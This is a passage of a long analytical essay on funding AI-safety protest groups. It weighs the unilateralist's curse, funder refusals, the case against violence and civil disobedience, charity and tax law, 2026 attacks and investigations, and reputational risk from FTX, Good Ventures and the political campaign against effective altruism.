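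A stunt that gives the public a lasting impression of a cause would be much harder to reverse. In Eevee's thread, Matrice Jacobine warned that people who blockade an AI company's office while talking about extinction will look like a "doomsayer caricature". If that is how millions of people first hear about the risk, other groups may spend years trying to change the impression. Nobody has shown that impressions of AI protests last that long, since most experiments measure reactions within minutes. But the possibility is serious enough that a funder considering a stunt should want to know why others refused to fund it.

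Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory of the curse but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for further testing, because later stages are meant to catch dangerous drugs. A demand for a treaty also has to get past legislators, opponents and foreign governments, so a donor can pay people to argue for one without being certain that every clause is wise. No such process limits the harm a stunt does to a movement's image, because that harm happens as soon as people see the stunt.

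Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for activities that carry a small chance of disaster, are poorly regulated or involve new technology, and that future AI combines all three. By his reasoning, a company that decides on its own to train a dangerous model is a much clearer case of the curse than a donor who pays for a march.

How cautious a funder should be also depends on how bad the worst projects are. A commenter from Manifund on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist* imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all of them would produce a total of +600. If two were worth +1,000 and three were worth −1,000, the total would be −1,000. Lawful volunteer groups probably resemble the first set, with many achieving little and a few doing modest damage, while disruptive stunts may be closer to the second.

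### Why other funders declined

The post, by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gives four explanations for why a project has not been funded. Other funders may never have considered it, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, for good reasons, or for reasons that don't matter to the next funder. The anonymised examples of good reasons include an applicant who produced no results or explanation after an earlier grant, an academic who presented a common line of research as new, and cases where the grantmaker found credible evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism or faked data. These problems might not show in an application, so a new donor could easily miss them.

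But investigations can also raise false alarms. The grantmaker once had minor concerns about an applicant, then learned that another funder had paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the concerns proved justified, so the other funder had made the better decision with less information.

The Long-Term Future Fund and others turn projects down mainly because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. This is another difference from the model, in which a refusal means that a funder thinks a project is harmful. Real funders refuse anything below their bar, even if they expect it to do some good. Suppose a project is worth +1 and every funder's bar is 2, with the same errors as before. Each funder has an 84 percent chance of declining it, and there is a 42 percent chance that all five do. A donor with a lower bar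 could still be right to fund it.

This explanation fits SFF's decision on PauseAI US as well as any other, because a group could be every recommender's next choice in the S-process and still receive nothing. Speculation granters had already supported PauseAI US, which is also evidence for this explanation. When the reader asked about SFF's reasons, Elmore was still waiting for feedback and promised to share what she could.

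Elmore was more definite about Open Philanthropy, telling readers of *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that it would not fund her group "for political reasons". This is an applicant's account of a funder's motives, and the phrase is ambiguous. Open Philanthropy may have been protecting its own relationships in Washington, in which case its refusal gives a private donor little evidence about whether the group's lobbying works. But if it thought the group would turn one party against AI safety, every donor should take that concern seriously.

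Some refusals have practical causes. Funding an individual activist can be awkward for a foundation, even if its staff admire the work. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* counts Elmore among people who are "difficult to support with philanthropic funds" and describes a deliberate effort to make grants that might otherwise not have been made.

### When refusals are not independent

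Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. You approve it, then learn that four other funders have declined. In the model, each funder is right 84 percent of the time, or 5.3 times as often as it is wrong. Your approval cancels one refusal, and the other three put the odds that the project is harmful at 5.3³, or about 149 to 1, so you should almost certainly decline.

Now suppose all four funders relied on the same adviser. Their refusals then count as one judgement, which your approval cancels, so the chance that the project is good returns to 50 percent. Real funders usually fall between this case and full independence, because they share some but not all of their information and assumptions.

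A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* described an extreme case in which 90 percent of a population gets its opinion from one guru. Anyone who disagrees seems to be defying a huge majority, although most of that majority never considered the question. Funders can be similarly careless in assuming that others approve of a project. Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would have done so, but in several cases the fund had already rejected them.

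AI safety funders could easily make the same mistake. Coefficient directs more than half of the money, and its chief donor, Dustin Moskovitz, joined Jaan Tallinn in funding SFF in 2026. Grantmakers often know and advise each other. Some also have financial interests in AI companies, and commenters on Elmore's appeal suspected that these interests affect decisions about groups that want to stop those companies. If these funders all assume that protest embarrasses serious researchers, ten refusals may reflect one untested belief, and a funder who defers to them would be rejecting the whole approach because of that belief.

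The standard remedy for the curse can make this worse. If a grantmaker hears Coefficient's opinion before reading an application, the two are less likely to reach opposite decisions by accident, but their agreement is also weaker evidence. The commenter who described the guru also advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A funder following this advice would write down an estimate before asking anyone else, so that they can then compare two separate judgements.

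Bostrom and colleagues admit that conformity might have done harm in the past. Most people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers probably thought it would be wrong, yet many outsiders would have wanted Daniel Ellsberg to do it. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also warned that their principle could strengthen groups that were already powerful and make matters worse where people already conformed too much. They cautioned that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones. Still, most large AI safety funders have given little or nothing to protest groups, so a rule that discouraged the few exceptions might leave such groups with almost no one to ask for money.

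### Asking for reasons

A donor considering a declined project should make an independent estimate, then find out who refused and why. The reasons should count for more than the number of refusals.

| Reason for declining | What another donor should do |
|---|---|
| No time, or the grant was too small | Ignore the refusal |
| Useful, but below the funder's bar | Compare the project with the donor's own alternatives |
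| A legal or institutional constraint | Check whether it applies to this donor |
| Doubts about the strategy | Test the argument, and count it once however many funders repeat it |
| Evidence of dishonesty or poor past work | Investigate, even if only one funder reports it |
| A risk of lasting harm to others | Refuse unless there is a convincing answer |

These reasons can be hard to get. Funders may hold private information or want to avoid publicly criticising a small group, and applicants might be afraid to apply if every refusal became public. Grantmakers also worry that others will copy their subjective judgements. In *Discussion about AI safety funding FB transcript*, a participant proposed a trusted third party who would know about every rejected proposal. Cautious funders could ask the third party about a project and be put in touch with whoever had turned it down. This would keep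 the details private and spare funders from writing up every decision, though it would depend on busy grantmakers answering questions.

Sometimes the funders who declined a project won't explain why. If the project is a lawful campaign whose likely worst result is wasted money, their silence is a weak reason to refuse, and a donor can start with a grant large enough to test the idea. A donor considering a stunt that might damage the whole field should wait until those funders have had a chance to describe what worried them.

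## Violence, lawbreaking and the limits on charitable money

Very few effective altruists think that reducing the risk of extinction justifies sabotage, but people who take the risk seriously should be able to explain what is wrong with the argument for it. A donor who multiplies small reductions in the risk by the world's population can seem to have as much reason to fund sabotage as a lawful campaign. If sabotage lowered the risk by as much as the campaign in the earlier estimate, it would also save 800,000 lives in expectation, which seems to outweigh a wrecked building or even several deaths. Counting future generations makes the difference far larger.

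### Why expected value does not justify violence

The simplest objection to violence is that attacking people is wrong, even if it would achieve its aim. An engineer with a legal job has a right not to be killed or injured for other people's benefit. Morality normally allows force in defence of others only against an imminent attack that nothing milder can stop. An engineer at an AI company is not about to kill anyone, and legislators and courts can still halt the work. But some philosophers think rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and extinction would put everyone's life at stake. Anyone who agrees with them needs further reasons to reject violence.

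Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that they should break the rules for everyone's good when doing so would mainly benefit themselves. People who conclude that they must do something terrible should therefore suspect their own reasoning. Suppose violence would help in one of every 1,000 situations where someone considers it, and people judge 95 percent of situations correctly. In 100,000 situations, they would choose violence rightly 95 times and wrongly 4,995 times. Fewer than 2 percent of the decisions to use violence would be right, and under the unilateralist's curse, one person acting alone on a mistaken judgment is enough to cause a disaster.

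Holden Karnofsky made a related argument in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. Anyone who maximises one thing will sacrifice whatever they have left out. A count of expected lives, for example, omits what it would be like to live in a society where people kill each other over forecasts. Karnofsky thought effective altruists were too confused about what is good to be sure they had left out nothing important, though he believed most of them avoided the danger by tempering their principles with moderation and ordinary decency.

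These warnings about error don't apply if the violence is assumed to work. Yudkowsky accepted this, allowing that an incorruptible AI might be right to kill one innocent person to save five, but he denied that a human could ever have the certainty the example requires. His argument doesn't resolve the thought experiment, but it applies to every decision a real person will face.

Violence would also probably fail. Several companies in more than one country train leading models, so an attack on one would leave the others working and give all of them a reason to hide what they do. Voters would probably turn against the cause, as they did against the party they associated with the unrest of 1968, and governments might restrict peaceful groups as well. This objection applies only if the attack would fail, so someone who has no other objection might change their mind on hearing a better plan.

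The last objection is that allowing violence would damage the trust that campaigners for a pause depend on. They need officials to meet them and company staff to confide in them, and they want rival governments to inspect each other's data centres. Few people would cooperate with a movement whose members might attack them after calculating that the benefits were large enough. A successful attack wouldn't undo the damage, because it comes from allowing violence at all. A critic can reply that survival is worth more than trust, but an open movement with thousands of members could not keep such a policy secret, and it would lose most of its influence long before it found a case where violence was justified.

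A funder should therefore refuse to support violence as a rule, rather than weigh each case. The rule could be wrong only in a case so exceptional that no grantmaker could reliably recognise it.

### Threats and attacks since November 2025

In November 2025, Stop AI alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. According to Transformer, the group denounced him and told the authorities and AI companies that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November, though a member of its security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. The next day, Stop AI identified the man as its co-founder Sam Kirchner, according to Techdirt. Kirchner had disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Much of this account comes from Stop AI, and none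 of these reports describes an attack on OpenAI's staff.

PauseAI US condemned the alleged threats and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, so even a group with strict rules can have a former partner who abandons those rules.

Two attacks followed in April 2026. On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days before the shooting. Police had reported no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

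On 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt at either place. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found a document on him that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" and made threats against Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, and federal prosecutors brought firearm and explosives charges.

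Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis, did not want to harm anyone, and had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI risk. The judge ordered a mental health evaluation, according to the Associated Press report *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Moreno-Gama later pleaded not guilty to the federal explosives charges too.

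PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence. Moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him, and the group banned him after the attack, according to The Decoder (2026). A moderator began deleting his messages as part of the usual procedure, but stopped after realising investigators might need them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

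In September, protesters vandalised an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). By early that month, vandals had also destroyed more than 240 number-plate cameras that use AI. According to Exame, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed both April attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organisation directing them (McCabe, 2026, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*).

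Researchers at the think tank also warned that people can turn to violence when they decide that peaceful methods are useless. Their example was the African National Congress, some of whose members formed an armed wing in 1961 after South African police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. PauseAI defends its own work with the same argument, saying that people with legitimate fears may act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. The argument is plausible, though PauseAI has an interest in making it. Moreno-Gama had found a peaceful group two years before the attack, but one case can't show how many other people such groups have calmed down.

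Altman thought fear of AI was justified but asked people to tone down their rhetoric. Groups can't stop describing a danger they believe in, but they can do so without treating individuals as killers. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chairs the trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was more careful that year, quickly parting with a new director of public engagement after learning that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risk. A funder can check in advance whether a group bans threats, who moderates its forums, and whether its leaders would report a dangerous member, as Stop AI's did.

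### The Ridglan rescues and civil disobedience

Effective altruists disagree about civil disobedience, which is a much harder question than violence. In spring 2026 they argued on the movement's online forum about Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company that breeds beagles for research. A state investigation had found serious breaches of animal cruelty law, but a settlement let the company sell dogs until July and keep experimenting on others. Activists broke in and removed some of the dogs.

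The main critic asked what would happen if everyone followed the activists' principle. If strong conviction justified forced entry, hundreds of people who believe that abortion is murder, or that immigration is destroying their civilisation, might smash their way into clinics and refugee charities. The critic also thought citizens of a democracy owe some respect to legitimately made laws, even though animals and future generations can't vote.

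The critic added that breaking the law has served effective altruism badly, and that a firm rule against it would have prevented the fraud at FTX, the movement's worst scandal, without preventing any of its main successes. The clearest historical cases of justified lawbreaking involved people who had no vote and broke the laws that excluded them. Their justification ended when they won the vote, but a principle that allows anyone who sees a grave injustice to break the law has no such limit.

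A participant in the March rescue answered that the law may have allowed it. Someone may break a car window to save a dog on a hot day, and the rescuers believed the dogs at Ridglan faced a similar danger. This is a necessity defence, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater and imminent harm. Another person asked whether an anti-abortion activist could use the same argument to kidnap a doctor. The reply was that kidnapping is violent, so a fairer comparison would be breaking into the clinic to disable its equipment. That comparison is fairer, but most supporters of the rescue would presumably still want the clinic protected from activists who use this argument.

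A legal scholar thought the critic had misunderstood democracy, because the rules that make animals property and prohibit trespass came from old common law, not from a vote. The scholar also pointed out that slaveholders had used fear of general disorder to condemn slave revolts. The common law origin of these rules weakens the claim that people have consented to every law, though legislators could change the law on trespass and have mostly chosen to keep it.

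Others argued that if an activist accepts jail and still thinks the action worthwhile, the penalty already accounts for the harm, much as a carbon tax makes drivers pay for their emissions. The critic replied with the example of a trip that is worth $101 to a driver and does $100 of damage to everyone else. If the government takes $100 in tax and throws it away, the driver gains $1, the damage remains, and society is $99 worse off. Prison is similar, because it greatly harms the prisoner and gives the victims nothing. The other side answered that the action might be worth $1,000 instead of $101, so the disagreement again depended on how much good the protest does.

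Most people who blockade an AI company can vote, and the trespass laws they break are not the laws they object to. They can argue that AI also endangers children and foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, but on the critic's test the blockade is still much harder to justify than a sit-in by people the law bars from voting. The necessity defence is also weak, because an AI catastrophe is not imminent in the way a dog's death in a hot car is. In 1991, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled out this defence for protesters who break a law they are not protesting against, though the ruling doesn't bind the state courts that usually hear trespass cases.

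These objections don't make every act of civil disobedience wrong. A short, open and peaceful sit-in harms few people, and protesters who accept arrest show that they take the danger seriously. But lawful campaigning could still work, because in 2026 members of Congress began calling for a pause. A funder who admires the protesters can reasonably pay for lawful campaigning instead.

### What American charities may spend on politics

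The law also limits what funders can pay for. In the United States, a 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose candidates for public office. It may lobby for or against particular legislation, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what it does. Most charities can instead choose a clearer limit, which lets them spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their annual spending and a smaller share of anything above that, up to $1 million in total. At most a quarter of this allowance can go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

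The 2024 appeal by PauseAI US implied a budget of about $300,000 a year. A charity of that size could spend up to $60,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $15,000 on grassroots lobbying. The limit applies to spending and not to unpaid time, so it suits groups that rely on volunteers. General arguments for a treaty also fall outside the limit until the president's representatives start negotiating it, because federal regulations don't treat a treaty as legislation before then. Asking Congress to pass a resolution calling for one would still count as lobbying.

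Private foundations such as Good Ventures face stricter rules, because a heavy tax makes it impractical for them to earmark grants for lobbying. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely and may also support candidates if this is not its primary activity, but its donors get no charitable tax deduction.

### Tax exemption and planned lawbreaking

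Setting up a 501(c)(4) would not solve the problem for a group like Stop AI. In Revenue Ruling 75-384 (1975), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered an organisation that promoted peace and disarmament through nonviolent direct action, mainly by sponsoring antiwar demonstrations where it urged people to break local laws, for example by blocking traffic. The IRS denied it exemption under both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4). It reasoned that charity law does not recognise an illegal purpose, and that encouraging crime adds to the burdens on government and harms the general welfare.

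Nonviolence and a widely shared aim did not protect the group, so they would not protect an AI group that organised blockades as its main activity. A few unplanned arrests at a lawful march are very different. Charities with a mixed record fall between these cases, and for them it matters how much of their work is illegal and whether their leaders approved it.

Donors can give their own money to a group that has no tax exemption, but if they knowingly pay for a crime, they may be guilty of helping to commit it. Organisers can be prosecuted too. In 2024, an English court sentenced five members of Just Stop Oil to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 protests, though the Court of Appeal later shortened the sentences.

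### English charities

In England and Wales, every purpose of a charity must be charitable, and changing the law or government policy doesn't qualify. In 1981 the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International, partly because it aimed to change the laws and decisions of foreign governments. An organisation that exists to obtain an AI treaty would probably be refused charitable status for the same reason.

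An existing charity has more freedom. The regulator, the Charity Commission, lets charities campaign for a change in the law if this helps them achieve a charitable purpose, such as advancing education or saving lives. Political activity can't become a charity's only continuing work, and a charity can never support a political party. Trustees can organise or join demonstrations, but they must obey the law and consider the risk to the charity's money and reputation. English law sets no fixed percentage for lobbying, which gives trustees more flexibility but less certainty than their American counterparts.

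An English foundation may also fund a campaign group that isn't a charity, as long as the money pays only for charitable work. In 2015, the Charity Commission pressed two foundations to promise never again to fund Cage, an advocacy group for people affected by the "war on terror". Cage challenged this in court, and the Commission accepted that it had no power to bind trustees' future decisions. A foundation that funds a controversial AI group could therefore face strong official pressure, but its trustees would still have to decide for themselves.

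### Tax investigations under NSPM-7

In September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Donald Trump gave American funders a new worry by signing National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. He told the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation was "directly or indirectly" financing either. Investigators' targets also include "institutional and individual funders" who sponsor or help the people responsible, according to Mondaq's *Turning Powerful Post 9-11 Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets*.

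The memorandum lists beliefs that supposedly motivate the violence, including anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender", but not opposition to AI. The free-speech group FIRE objects that the list encourages officials to investigate people for their opinions, and says undercover agents in Minnesota compiled files on people who had only attended activist meetings.

In November 2026, the New York Times reported on an internal IRS memo about work by the agency's criminal investigators between March and July. As part of that work, they opened at least four criminal investigations and referred at least four tax-exempt groups for civil audits. They also helped the FBI search nonprofits' tax filings for problems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump's IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026). Officials had discussed a fast way to remove the tax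 exemption of groups whose leaders faced criminal charges, but IRS lawyers doubted that it was legally sound, and the agency had not adopted it.

**No AI safety group or funder is known to be under investigation.** The memo does not name the groups, so outsiders can't rule out that one is. Press examples mostly involve immigration protests and people whom the administration links to Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement. In September, Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* reported that 13 IRS employees were at the FBI centre that carries out the policy, but that there was no known attempt to revoke a charity's tax exemption for political reasons.

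AI groups still have some cause for concern. According to documents that Wired obtained and SOFX described in *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026), federal and local agencies were already tracking "anti-tech extremism" by June 2026. The US attorney in San Francisco promised to treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. Moreno-Gama's 34 forum messages don't make PauseAI's donors responsible for his actions, but an official who wanted to examine the group's finances could cite them as a reason.

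The government's legal powers are narrower than the memorandum suggests. Congress has defined domestic terrorism but has not made it a separate crime, according to CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links*. A 2003 law automatically suspends the tax exemption of terrorist organisations, but it was aimed at foreign terrorism and may not cover domestic groups, according to Mondaq's *Strong Policies Shield Tax-Exempts From 'Domestic Terror' Probes*. Federal law also forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. A charity that loses its exemption can challenge the decision in court, though an investigation could use up a small group's money long before a judge ruled.

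The same Mondaq guide advises nonprofits to screen the groups they fund for warning signs and to consider grant terms that prohibit violence, intimidation and unlawful conduct. PauseAI Global and PauseAI US already have rules or policies against lawbreaking, so they could accept such terms with little change, but Stop AI would have to give up its blockades.

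## Reputational risk as a reason to refuse

Even if a campaign is lawful, well run and likely to help, a funder may turn it down because of what people would say about the grant. Holly Elmore may have meant this when she said that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". Funders usually call this worry reputational risk, but the term covers several kinds of damage, and only some are good reasons to refuse.

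### Four kinds of damage

The mildest kind of reputational risk is embarrassment to the donor. A newspaper might mock the grant, or the donor might have to defend it to friends who think it foolish.

A grant can also hurt the funder's other grantees. If one foundation pays for both a blockade and a policy institute, congressional staff may stop taking the institute's calls. The damage can reach the whole cause, including groups that never took the funder's money, if voters or one political party come to associate AI safety with people they dislike.

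Sometimes a funder simply deserves the blame, because it paid for something wrong.

An impartial funder, who gives everyone's interests equal weight, shouldn't count a donor's embarrassment for much, because it affects one person and the grant is meant to reduce a danger to billions. Embarrassment matters more if it would lead the donor to give less. Staff at Coefficient Giving have to consider that, since so many of their grantees depend on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These two donors can't use the same argument so easily, because they decide how much to give.

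Reputational harm to other grantees or to the cause falls on people who did not choose the grant, so an impartial funder should count all of it, even if the criticism is unfair. It is part of *qH*, the expected harm that a funder subtracts from a grant's expected benefit. But if a grant draws deserved blame because it pays for intimidation, the reason to refuse is the intimidation, and the grant would be just as wrong if nobody heard of it. A funder can therefore ask whether an objection would still hold if the grant stayed secret forever. If it would, the objection is moral, and calling it reputational risk makes it sound negotiable. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how likely people are to find out and who would suffer.

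### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million across several causes by September. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned and warned grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Grantees who had hired staff or left jobs because of those promises had to look for other money immediately.

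Grantees who had already received their money could be made to return it. Sam Bankman-Fried had been spending his customers' deposits, and American bankruptcy law can require people to return gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, even if they knew nothing about the fraud. The fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's new managers also went to court in 2023 to get records from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) about $6.5 million it had received the year before.

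The collapse caused all four kinds of damage, though not to the same people. Bankman-Fried deserved the blame he got. Former colleagues had reportedly warned some of the movement's leaders about him years earlier, so those leaders may deserve some blame too. The people running small research projects on his money did nothing wrong, but many outsiders didn't distinguish between these groups. Moskovitz, who had his own foundation and no part in the fraud, complained in 2024 that outsiders still saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'".

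FTX is therefore good evidence that blame spreads within the movement, but weaker evidence for refusing to fund protesters, because the wrongdoer was a donor and the damage spread from him to his grantees. A rule against controversial grants would not have stopped the movement from accepting his money. One commenter on the EA Forum saw a closer parallel. They thought the fund had paid too quickly for projects that looked bad, and that this had made Open Philanthropy look bad too, although it had never chosen those projects.

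### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

Berger (2024) told the forum on 14 June, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than a tenth of any one programme. Good Ventures explained in its own announcement that it had expanded too fast. Each new area took its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to focus on work they felt more committed to. The foundation said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and admitted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded.

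The announcement did not name the areas. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, one reader listed those they knew of, including wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and had lost funding himself, guessed that the donors were avoiding work that might hurt their public image or was strange. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, though he thought the damage affected the whole movement, not just his family. Research on digital minds, for example, might make people think that AI safety was only about conscious machines turning on their makers. He later withdrew his agreement because readers kept reducing everything he said to public relations. He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and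 said that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than money.

Some of his reasons had little to do with outsiders. After thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he remained unconvinced that it should take money from chickens, cows and pigs. He worried about retribution for his political giving. He also disliked discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it had positive expected value. Donors are entitled to act on that last reason, but an impartial funder could not.

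Habryka answered that strange ideas had attracted much of the field's talent and some of its other donors, including Jaan Tallinn. He also warned that a donor who visibly gives in to reputational threats will face more of them. Another commenter pointed out that most of the past year's bad press had been about areas Good Ventures still funded. Moskovitz replied that he followed the "less is less" school of PR, in which fewer targets attract fewer attacks. Another participant thought that leaving the strange projects to other funders could produce more bad press, since those funders might care less than Moskovitz did about the movement's image.

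Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025) gave a longer list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, had noticed the gaps as a recommender for SFF. His categories included digital sentience, outreach to high school students, the rationalist community and many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation. He put MIRI in the rationalist category, so it may have been on the list for reasons unrelated to its call for a treaty.

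Good Ventures reversed part of the policy on 1 October 2025. It reopened digital minds as a funding area and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### The campaign against effective altruism in 2026

Donald Trump's allies had been attacking the movement's AI spending for most of a year before the criticism became an official theme. In November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the White House adviser David Sacks blamed what he called "propaganda money" for Americans' poor opinion of AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, though the gap could have many other causes.

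The attacks grew in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and that Sacks had described groups linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Semafor's Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, identified effective altruists as the campaign's chosen enemy.

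A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued foreigners over citizens, "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. A section called "The Anthropic knot" named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela as builders of the network. The adviser also mentioned abortion and veganism, without directly linking either to Amodei.

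Anthropic had already tried to distance itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has denied being a member. But Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because people had become curious. According to Khaleej Times, he added that the movement had for many years given much more to global health than to AI. That balance may soon change, since Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI this year.

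The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public about AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The pollster David Shor found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, and said AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, as Zvi noted in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation probably explain the rise, and the campaign may have slowed it somewhat.

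Polls also measure only part of the damage. Republicans in Congress or the White House could block a bill that most of their voters support. A senior official told Axios that the White House had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird". If officials come to see everyone in AI safety that way, researchers and campaigners will lose access to them.

### Humans First

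Humans First campaigns against the political influence of AI companies and, more recently, against new data centres. Its first organisers came from both the left and the right. In March 2026, Jordan Schachtel alleged in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had invented it as a fake grassroots movement to win over conservatives. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that Sacks shared the article in a post that drew more than 21 million views, and that Elon Musk called it "troubling".

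Part of the charge is true. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that two people from CAIS, including its managing director, Oliver Zhang, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated the group and given it an initial loan, which Humans First would repay from donations.

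The claim that Moskovitz paid for it is much weaker. The Dossier says CAIS has received more than $12 million from Coefficient. Open Philanthropy's published grants to CAIS in 2022 and 2023 show a link between the two organisations, but they came more than two years before Humans First existed. None of these reports traces the loan to a particular donor.

CAIS rejected the idea that the movement had used it to plant a group among conservatives, and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". This responds to the charge about influence but does not address the loan. Joe Allen, a writer who worked with Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and helped found Humans First, said he had covered AI for years and that nobody had recruited him as a front.

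In April, Humans First made the Republican activist Amy Kremer its chair, decided to work only with conservatives, and said its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. Schachtel took this as a confession that the coalition had been secretly left-wing, but after a month of fighting such accusations, it had an obvious motive to split whether or not they were true. According to Spitfire News, Kremer co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A funder worried about embarrassment from the left would have reason to avoid her too.

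The accusations continued after the split. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relayed a Fox News finding that Green Party members had organised some of the group's July protests and that turnout at five of them was low. Kremer's record makes it hard to call the group's conservatism a pretence, but "grassroots" is more doubtful, because professionals founded the group and few people seem to have attended the protests.

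Those professionals still did something that most AI safety groups could not have done. Humans First organised a letter in which more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including Bannon, urged the White House to require a review of the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* described the group simply as conservative. A funder that refused to support the group because of the controversy would have had to count the loss of that letter among the downsides of refusing.

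### Irreplaceable

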